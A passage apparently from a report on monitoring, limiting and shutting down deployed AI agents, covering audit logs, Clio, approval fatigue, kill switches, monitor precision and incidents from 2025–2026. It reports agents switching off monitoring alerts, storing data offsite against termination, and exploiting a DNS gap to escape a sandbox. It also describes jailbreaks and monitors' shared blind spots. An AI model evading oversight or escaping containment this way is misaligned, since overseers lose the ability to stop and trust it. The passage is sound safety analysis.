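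For most systems, the article leaves the developer to work out which events matter for these purposes. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The last item records a human check, like the approvals in an agent's audit trail.

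The article doesn't mention tool calls, reasoning or protection against tampering, but a developer could reasonably conclude that an agent's tool calls are relevant events, because most of an agent's risk comes from what it does with its tools. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, suggests that a single log of a model's runs can serve all three purposes. Staff could use it to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detect drift and follow the system's daily operation.

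Technical standards for agent records mostly specify names and formats. If a company follows OpenTelemetry's default of leaving out message text, its audit trail may not show why an agent chose the live database.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

An agent needs its own credential. If the coding agent logs in with an engineer's account, the records will make it look as if the engineer emptied the database. If all one million daily tasks share a single account, investigators will know that the agent did it but may struggle to find the task.

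A good credential identifies the agent and its version, the person it is acting for, and what it is permitted to do. It should also expire when the task is likely to be over. For the slow tests, the company could have issued a two-hour credential that covered only the test repository and the test database. The live database would then have rejected the clean-up script even if no monitor had detected the danger.

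This is harder when agents hand parts of a task to other agents, as they increasingly do. A helper should receive no more access than the agent that called it, and its credential should record the whole chain, from the engineer to the first agent to the helper. Otherwise a series of helpers could accumulate permissions that nobody meant to combine. Giving each agent a separate credential also lets the company withdraw one agent's access and leave the others working.

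An agent misled by a hidden instruction still acts under its own name and within its permissions, so a valid credential doesn't show that an action was right. Identity helps mainly to limit the damage and find its source.

People outside the company may also want to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most do not disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI. Disclosure is a weaker requirement than identification, because an agent could disclose that it is an AI system without saying which one it is or who sent it.

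The index covers 45 items of information about each agent, including how it identifies itself, how its users can monitor it and whether it has an emergency stop. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 resulting entries (17%). In the safety category, they found none for 135 of 240 (56%). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had found a similar imbalance, with ample information about what agents could do and little about how developers managed the risks.

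These figures measure only what companies disclose. The researchers used public documents and did not test how the agents behave, so a company with excellent but undisclosed monitoring could appear to have none. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The index also leaves out products that companies use only internally and agents that can only write code, so it offers little evidence about systems like the software company's agent.

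Nearly all of the indexed agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The developers of these models therefore have an unusually wide view of how people use agents, including agents sold under other companies' names.

### Finding patterns across conversations

A developer with millions of users cannot have staff read everything, and a classifier finds only the kinds of harm that someone has trained it to find. Anthropic built a system called Clio to search for patterns that nobody had specified in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

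1. A model reads each conversation and writes short descriptions of it, called facets, such as the task that the user wanted done. Software computes other facets directly, such as the number of turns.
2. Software groups conversations whose descriptions have similar meanings.
3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each group, or cluster, and gives the cluster a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings.
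5. Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can colour the clusters by size, language or the share of requests that the model refused.

To group the conversations, Clio first turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then uses a standard method called k-means. The method starts with k provisional centres and assigns every conversation to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of the conversations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until little changes. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

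Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its cluster, so the sum is the total squared distance between conversations and their centres. Two requests with similar meanings can be in the same cluster even if they use different words or different languages.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. First, the model that describes each conversation has instructions to omit private details. Second, the system discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Third, the model that summarises each cluster has the same instructions as the first. Fourth, another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private details.

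Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It recovered the broad topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the software company could analyse its million daily tasks for roughly $490 a day, though the actual cost would probably be higher because an agent's records are usually much longer than a chat.

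The accuracy figure shows that Clio can sort conversations by subject, which is easier than finding abuse. The privacy audit does not guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text, and they acknowledge that several layers might fail together. Three of the four layers depend on a language model, so a detail that one model fails to recognise as private may get past the others. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies the extraction of private information from the kind of summaries that Clio produces.

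### Using Clio for safety

When Anthropic uses Clio to search for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. In one search, Clio found a large cluster of conversations, spread across many accounts, that all requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Other searches led to accounts that were being used to resell access to Claude.

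Anthropic also used Clio when it was especially unsure what to expect. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer and ran Clio on a large sample of the resulting conversations to look for harms its tests had missed. It did the same with conversations about politics before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

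Tamkin and colleagues used Clio's clusters to find errors in the output of Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat strength of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so they would not have found errors that the model and the classifiers shared.

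Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it cannot detect a single case of extreme misuse. Finding no abuse also does not prove that none took place. Anthropic does not act automatically on a cluster alone, because some of the accounts in it may belong to innocent users.

Whether harmful tasks form a cluster also depends on the facet used to group them. Suppose 60 of the coding agent's 100 harmful tasks in a day result from the same hidden instruction on a popular web page. Those 60 will be scattered among ordinary repairs and updates if the company groups tasks by what the engineers asked for, but they may form a cluster if it groups them by what the agent did without being asked. The other 40, if they are unrelated accidents, probably won't form a cluster either way.

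### An espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which individual requests showed little sign of the attack. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

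The attackers had split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. At its peak, the activity ran at several operations per second, too fast for a person to do by hand.

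Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. They used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

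The case is good evidence that monitoring over time can find harm that isn't visible in individual requests. It is also evidence that such monitoring can be late, because the attackers had broken into some systems before Anthropic detected them. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had been running or exactly which signal alerted it. It could see only what the group did with Claude, and it is the only source for most of these details.

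A high request rate would be a poor signal on its own, because the software company's coding agent completes about 12 tasks a second on average, nearly all of them harmless. The rate is more informative when combined with what the requests are for and whose systems they affect, but the analyst has to read the content to find that out.

### Privacy and detail

The records these methods rely on can also harm the people they describe. A full audit trail of the coding agent would contain customers' data, engineers' unfinished ideas and, after a leak, the leaked password. A company can reduce the risk from recording passwords and other secrets by storing only a fingerprint of each one. An investigator can then confirm that the same password appeared in two places without being able to read it.

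Clio illustrates the trade-off because Anthropic runs it in two ways. With all its privacy layers, it can show that many people ask for help with a certain kind of task, but not who they are. Without two of those layers, staff can use it to find individual accounts, and an employee could misuse it to watch a particular person. Anthropic relies on access controls to prevent this and has not built in any analysis by location, but outsiders have to trust that the company follows its own rules.

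Privacy commitments can also leave gaps in monitoring. Anthropic has agreed not to retain data from some trusted organisations, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded those organisations' accounts even from safety searches. If an attacker gained control of one of these accounts, Clio would not detect the resulting misuse.

Deciding how long to store data poses a similar problem. If the software company deletes all text after a day, it can't reconstruct a three-week attack, but if it keeps everything for years, one break-in could expose a vast amount of private material. A reasonable compromise is to keep the times, tools, agent identities and scopes for a long period, but delete the full text sooner unless a monitor has flagged the task. The company should also record who looks at the text, so that there is an audit trail for the monitoring staff too.

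The balance between monitoring and privacy differs for internal and public use. Engineers who use a coding agent at work probably expect some supervision, but a manager could also use the records to see who works slowly or asks naive questions. This would give staff a reason to avoid the monitored system. Companies should therefore allow access to the records only for safety investigations, even if the law would allow more.

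### Whether monitoring users is control

The main argument against counting user monitoring as control is that the harm comes from the user, not the AI system. In the espionage case, Claude Code was working as its operators directed, and the fault lay with their purpose. Banning an account does not change the model. On this view, user monitoring belongs with fraud detection, or with the protection of society at large, where the 2026 Singapore Consensus now puts it.

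However, an AI system includes the permissions through which people use it, so a ban does change the system's behaviour. Before the ban, Claude Code was breaking into computers for the attackers. Afterwards it could no longer do so through the banned accounts, so the ban meets the definition of an intervention. The argument is stronger for agents because they do so much of the harmful work themselves. A company that monitored only its agent's actions would often search the same records as one that monitored only its users, and neither would know at the start whether a person, a hidden instruction or the model had caused the problem.

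User monitoring should count as control when a company looks for harmful use of its own system and can change what the system does in response. Anthropic used Clio both to search for coordinated spam accounts and to study how many people ask Claude for help with web development. Only the spam search counts as control, because the web development study was meant to understand demand.

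## Limiting, pausing and shutting down a deployed system

When monitoring reveals harm, someone has to decide how much of the system to stop. Blocking a single command may leave the cause in place, while a shutdown also stops the system's useful work. The table lists the main interventions, roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Intervention | Usual trigger | Who can order it | What it breaks | Reversible? |
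|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | None, as it applies from the start | The deployer's administrators | Tasks with needs that nobody foresaw | Yes, by granting access |
| Sandbox | None, as it applies from the start | Whoever runs the agent's computing environment | Work that depends on live services | Yes, by opening a connection |
| Rate limit | Activity above a set rate | Developer or deployer | Large legitimate jobs, which slow down | Yes, at once |
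| Blocking one output or act | A fixed rule or a classifier's score | Software, under a policy that the developer or deployer sets | One answer or one step | Usually, by allowing a second attempt |
| Human approval | An act on a list of risky acts | The user or a reviewer | Speed, and the reviewer's other work | A refusal is, an approval only if the act is |
| Restricting an account | Signs of misuse | Whoever provides the service | All the account holder's work, including legitimate work | Yes, for example after an appeal |
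| Removing a tool | A flaw in the tool, or repeated harm through it | Developer or deployer | Every task that uses the tool | Yes |
| Rollback | Harmful behaviour after an update | Whoever released the update | Improvements that came with the update | Yes, by releasing a repaired version |
| Pause | A serious alert that nobody can yet explain | The user for one task, security staff for the whole system | Deadlines, and work that depends on the system | Yes, if the system saved its state |
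| Shutdown | Danger that narrower measures cannot contain | Senior managers or a government | Everything that depends on the system | In part, since unfinished work may be lost |

The order depends on scope. Pausing one task, for example, is less disruptive than taking a tool away from every copy of an agent.

The companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar sequence, IBM's "containment ladder". It starts by slowing an agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The aim is to match the response to the severity of the problem, rather than having only the options of letting the agent continue or killing it.

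Operators should generally use the mildest measure that contains the harm, but they may not know at first which one that is. If the coding agent leaks a password, the cause could be a malicious customer, a hidden instruction on a web page or a faulty update, and each needs a different response. It can therefore make sense to start with a severe measure and relax it as they learn more.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each workload could safely resume.

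### Limits that apply from the start

Standing limits work without an alert or a decision, so they also reduce harm that no monitor detects. Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, is difficult to apply because nobody can foresee every need. When a test requires a table that exists only in the live database, a hurried administrator may grant access to the whole database and forget to withdraw it. With a short-lived credential, that access would expire anyway.

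A sandbox's weak points are often the services it shares with the outside, such as a server that supplies software packages. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models had exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure to gain internet access. OpenAI has since redesigned its research networks so that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

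How much a second barrier helps depends on whether both can fail for the same reason. If each barrier misses one attempt in 100 and their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If both rely on the same faulty list of permitted addresses, the second adds almost no protection.

Rate limits reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone notices, but they have to count the right thing. The clean-up script that emptied the customer database deleted 212,000 records in one tool call, so a limit on calls per minute would not have stopped it. A limit of 1,000 deleted records per task would have stopped it, and few ordinary repairs would reach that limit.

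### From a single block to a rollback

An agent may look for another way to do something after software blocks it, so the operator also needs a rule for what happens next. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit cited in the companion report, distinguishes three responses to a detected failure: stop the agent, refer the matter to a person, or let the agent try again with a revised plan. The operator might allow a new plan after one blocked upload, but should probably call in a person if the agent tries to upload the same file a third time.

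Restricting an account affects everything its holder does with it. If 500 engineers use the same account to access a developer's model, banning that account for one person's misuse cuts off all of them. Separate credentials would let the developer suspend only that person, though a determined attacker could open a new account.

Removing a tool can also disrupt many harmless tasks. Suppose 60 of the coding agent's 100 daily harmful tasks result from an instruction hidden on one web page, and 200,000 of its million daily tasks use the web browser. Disabling the browser would prevent the 60 harmful tasks but hamper 199,940 harmless ones. If the instruction has not spread to other pages, blocking that page would prevent the same harm while hampering far fewer harmless tasks.

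Rolling back the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, may not be enough for an agent that keeps notes between sessions. Restoring an earlier model does not remove instructions that the agent has since saved to its memory, so the restored model may repeat the behaviour that prompted the rollback.

The companion report discusses this problem under "runtime assurance", the principle that an agent in use should continue to meet the conditions under which it was approved. It advises developers to check new information before an agent stores it and to keep earlier copies of the agent's memory that they can restore. It also cites work from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which agents that learned from experience became less safe because of what they remembered.

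### Checking before an act or reviewing afterwards

Suppose the coding agent starts to do something harmful while taking 12 actions a minute. Monitoring needs 5 minutes to detect the problem, staff need 10 minutes to decide what to do, and stopping the agent takes another minute. The number of actions that pass in that time is:

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Suppose a deployed system takes 12 actions per minute. If it takes 5 minutes to detect a problem, 10 minutes to decide to stop the system and 1 minute to stop it, the system will take 12 × (5 + 10 + 1) = 192 actions between the start of the problem and the shutdown.

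The agent takes 120 of these actions while the decision is being made. If software paused the agent as soon as the monitor raised an alert, only 72 actions would go through. A faster stop button would prevent at most 12.

The company could instead check actions before they happen. A two-second check on each of the 192 actions would take 6.4 minutes and slow the agent's work by 40%. Checking only the riskiest 5% would add about 19 seconds, or 2%.

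The company can limit its checks to risky actions only if it can identify those actions beforehand. A list of dangerous commands would have missed the clean-up script, which is routine, but a rule that required a check on any change to live customer data would have caught it.

A check is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the harm from delay and false alarms. The expected saving per action is p × q × L, where p is the probability that the action is harmful, q is the share of harmful actions that the check catches, and L is the permanent loss from a harmful action. If one database deletion in 10,000 is harmful, the check catches 90% of those, and each would cause $50,000 of permanent damage, the check saves an average of $4.50 per deletion, which easily justifies a two-second delay. For an edit that an engineer can reverse in a minute, L is close to zero and later review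 is enough.

A reviewer who checks an action after it happens has more evidence, including its result and the steps around it, and can take longer without delaying the agent. In August 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first detecting concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they could not, the company expected them to pause the activity. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

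Pausing by default is a sensible rule because the agent no longer gets extra time when people fail to resolve a disagreement. But an agent as fast as the one in the example could still take 720 actions in that hour. Review this slow is suitable for damage that people can repair, but irreversible actions need to be checked before the agent takes them.

### Human approval and the habit of saying yes

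The most cautious check makes the agent wait for a person's approval. Singapore's guidance for agents, as described in the companion report, recommends approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible acts, unusual behaviour and anything beyond the limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, required the user to confirm acts with real-world consequences beforehand and to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. It declined some high-risk tasks altogether.

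Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. According to the companion report, those people must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14, like Article 12 on logging, probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

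A person may have all these powers and still rarely use them. A reviewer who had to approve every action of an agent that takes 12 a minute would have five seconds for each. Sending only risky tasks for approval helps but does not remove the problem. Suppose the software company sends 10,000 of its million daily tasks for approval, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 83 hours of work a day, and reviewers see about 110 harmless requests for each harmful one. Someone who has approved 100 requests in a row without a problem will be inclined to approve the next.

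The companion report calls this approval fatigue and notes that, in submissions to the US government, both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identified it as a core weakness. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it, for instance by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries of harmful acts. These are mostly warnings from companies with experience of the problem, not measurements of how many harmful requests reviewers approve.

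Anthropic's data on how people use its agents are more direct but harder to interpret. Compared with new users, experienced users more often let agents act without individual approval, but they also interrupt agents more often. Fewer approvals could mean that they have become careless, but the interruptions suggest that some now watch for signs of trouble instead of approving each step. The companion report concludes that oversight changes form with experience, which is plausible, although frequent interruptions do not prove that users interrupt the right tasks.

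One remedy is to ask people less often, and Microsoft has argued for sending them only uncertain or high-impact actions. Another is to make each request easier to judge. The companion report treats this as part of "legibility", which is how well people can understand what an agent is doing and why. The report mentions a proposed standard explanation that combines a summary of the agent's plan, a record of its tool calls and their results, and signs of whether it has followed the rules.

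For the clean-up script, a useful request would name the live customer database, give the number of records at risk and mention that backups are off. Software should take these facts from the command and the server, not from the agent's description.

Some companies also plan to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for common mistakes but risky for rare ones. An agent that causes harm in one task out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without causing any (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A clean record over 1,000 tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent can safely delete customer data unsupervised.

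### Why stopping is hard

To stop an agent, the operator has to find every part of it that is still running. If an agent can call five helpers, each helper can call five more, and those can do the same, one task may involve 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 helpers. Ending the first agent's process may leave its helpers running on other machines. Anthropic's service for managed agents therefore limits how far agents can delegate and how many can run at once in a session.

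Revoking helpers' credentials is often more reliable than hunting for their processes, because a helper that keeps running without credentials can do much less. This requires credentials that record which agent called which helper. Scheduled jobs need separate attention, since a job the agent set up for midnight will start even if the agent stopped at noon. The companion report leaves the safe retirement of agents, including ending helpers and background tasks, to future research.

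A sudden stop can cause damage. If the coding agent is moving customer records to a new database and stops halfway, neither database is complete. Engineers can reduce this risk by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Google Cloud has proposed a similar method for agents, an "undo stack" that lets someone reverse a group of actions together.

Some actions, such as leaking a password, cannot be undone, though the company can replace the password. The companion report holds whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects.

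Shutting down a system that people depend on also requires a safe replacement. Suppose an AI system sorts 2,000 emergency calls an hour and the remaining staff can handle only 300. A shutdown would leave 1,700 callers an hour waiting, so managers would hesitate to order one even with good reason. The service needs simpler software or reserve staff that can take over, and it has to practise switching over before an emergency.

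Legislators have concentrated on the ability to stop a system. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. This requirement would be useful, but a company that is able to shut down a model could still be afraid to do so because it has no replacement ready.

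### Whether a system might avoid being stopped

An AI system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no wish to survive. An agent with a strong tendency to finish its task may treat a stop command as another obstacle, because stopping would prevent it from finishing.

There is some evidence that AI agents behave in ways that could make them harder to stop. OpenAI's agents have weakened and switched off monitoring alerts during coding work. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that agents stored information on an outside site in case some of them were terminated. This could allow other agents to continue the same work, though storing information is different from resisting a shutdown.

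The evidence so far does not show that deployed systems commonly resist being stopped, and some of it suggests they do not. Anthropic's data indicate that agents stop to consult people more often as tasks become more complex. Published accounts of a September 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop a training run, attribute the failure to the company's automatic stop and confusion among staff. They describe no attempt by the agent to prevent the stop.

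Protecting against resistance takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway. The companion report recommends that developers build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with system privileges that the agent lacks. A Singapore government case study gives the same advice for kill switches. The software company could run its stop command from a separate server that the coding agent cannot access. If the command were a file on the agent's server, the agent might delete it during an ordinary clean-up without intending to avoid a shutdown.

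### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June a US government order restricted both models under export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw them from all users the same day. The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) attributes the order to the Department of Commerce.

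Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The order prohibited access by foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The mildest intervention that would satisfy an order may be unavailable unless someone has prepared for it.

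Anthropic complied but objected. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), it argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of such a widely used model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration.

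If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm, since an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. The government also had to act before the two weeks of joint review, when it may not have known what the method could do.

The shutdown could end because Anthropic trained a classifier, a narrower intervention that, by the company's account, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day suspension. Users now face more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

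Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale could help companies and governments choose a proportionate response. The published outline does not yet include a severity threshold that would justify withdrawing a model.

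### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the training run that led to OpenAI's pause. On 20 September, an agent was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access and found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

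A person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Between the alert and the stop, an agent that took 12 actions a minute would have taken about 2,000. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

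OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running a model with access to tools) for its most capable models. The pause was a response to one agent's questions to a chatbot, but the underlying problem was broader, because the company's argument that its training was safe had assumed that models could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any that did.

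Further investigation undermined both assumptions. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and its monitoring had not rated all of them as severely as the company expected. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it had not reached the outside service. Stopping only the run that prompted the alert would have left the same gap in similar runs.

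OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running further attack tests. It restricted DNS requests to a short list and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the September access. Then it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how it moved its training to offline environments and gives the results of those tests.

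The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services that let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and changed its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

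The tests are good evidence that the pause was useful, because they revealed ways out of the environments that OpenAI had not known about, but they are weaker evidence that the environments are now secure. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that are harder to exploit may exist.

Outside confirmation is also incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified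 the fixes.

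## Testing whether a monitor works

A monitor can do well in a test and still be of little use in practice, because harmful tasks are usually much rarer in real use than in the test. Its operator also needs to know how many harmful tasks it misses and whether it stays accurate as the AI system and its uses change.

### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose the software company monitors its coding agent with a classifier that has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The classifier flags 95 of the day's 100 harmful tasks. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. Its precision is therefore 95 out of 5,095, or about 1.9%, so staff find about 53 false alarms for every harmful task it catches.

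The general formula is:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate, and π is the base rate, the share of all tasks that are harmful. When harm is this rare, precision depends mostly on false positives. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2%, but lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 16%.

A monitor's precision depends on how common harmful cases are where it is used. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, tested a language model as a monitor. It detected 95.4% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. Harmful cases made up 8.1% of the test set, so the monitor's precision was about 60%. *StepShield* calls this base rate realistic, but for the coding agent it would mean 81,000 harmful tasks a day. At the agent's actual rate of one in 10,000, the same monitor would flag about 56,000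 harmless tasks a day, and its precision would be 0.17%.

The company could improve precision by having a slower, more capable reviewer model check whatever the classifier flags. If the reviewer model keeps 90% of the harmful tasks and 2% of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 100 harmless tasks remain, and precision rises to about 46%. If staff spend three minutes on each flag, their work falls from about 255 hours a day to about 9, but the company misses nine or ten more harmful tasks a day.

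Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that do offensive security work, reports precision and recall separately, as well as F1, a score that combines them. A miss lets a forbidden action go ahead, whereas a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person. *ScopeJudge* therefore recommends two settings, one that keeps recall high at low cost and one that raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply. The software company might use the second setting for changes to live customer data and the first, cheaper one for everything else.

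### When two monitors share blind spots

Multiplying the two monitors' rates gives the share of tasks that both flag, which is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% for harmful tasks and 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.01% for harmless ones. These figures are correct only if the company measured the reviewer model's rates on tasks that the classifier had already flagged.

Rates measured on ordinary tasks would be misleading. A harmless task that the classifier flags probably looks suspicious, perhaps because the agent deleted many files for a good reason, and it may look suspicious to the reviewer model too. If the reviewer model also flags 30% of these harmless tasks instead of 2%, 1,500 false alarms remain. Precision is then about 5%, and staff need 79 hours a day for review.

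In Kramár and colleagues' tests of Gemini's probes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of legitimate cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. The team's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively.

Multiplying two monitors' miss rates can underestimate how many harmful tasks escape both. Suppose a classifier and a reviewer model both read every task, and staff investigate whenever either one flags something. Of 100 harmful tasks a day, the classifier misses 5% and the reviewer model misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.5%, or one harmful task every two days. But if the reviewer model misses every task that the classifier misses, five harmful tasks escape each day, ten times as many. This could happen if neither monitor recognises a password that the agent has encoded.

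*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models resemble each other more, even after accounting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

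A majority vote among several models can be less informative than it looks if the models share errors. In an example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), eight of ten models prefer the same answer, but three of the eight share a blind spot, so their votes provide less evidence than three independent ones. The study measured shared errors on sets of preferences between answers, so it doesn't show how much monitors' errors overlap when they judge an agent's actions.

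This problem becomes more important as developers hand more oversight to AI. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and people may struggle to understand and verify the result. The Consensus lists methods for verifying such oversight as a research priority.

Combining different kinds of monitor probably helps more than adding another of the same kind. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared several combinations on failures unlike those in the monitors' training data. A guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, had an average recall of 38.8% at a 1% false positive rate. An ensemble of guard models had a recall of 37.0%, while pairing the guard model with a detector of unusual text raised recall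 to 43.1%. The guard model's recall was 33.7% at a 0.5% false positive rate, the same rate as the software company's classifier, so the 95% recall in the example may be optimistic for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

To calculate recall, the company has to know how many harmful tasks the monitor did not flag. One way to estimate this is to review a random sample of unflagged tasks. Suppose staff review 3,000 and find nothing harmful. The upper limit on the share of harmful tasks, p, comes from this equation:

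(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.1%. If the true share were any higher, a sample of this size would contain no harmful task less than 5% of the time. (A handy approximation for this 95% limit is 3 divided by the sample size.)

The company has about 995,000 unflagged tasks a day, so a limit of 0.1% allows about 1,000 harmful ones among them. The classifier catches 95 a day, so its recall could be as low as 9%. After 150 hours of review, the staff would be unable to distinguish this from the true recall of 95%.

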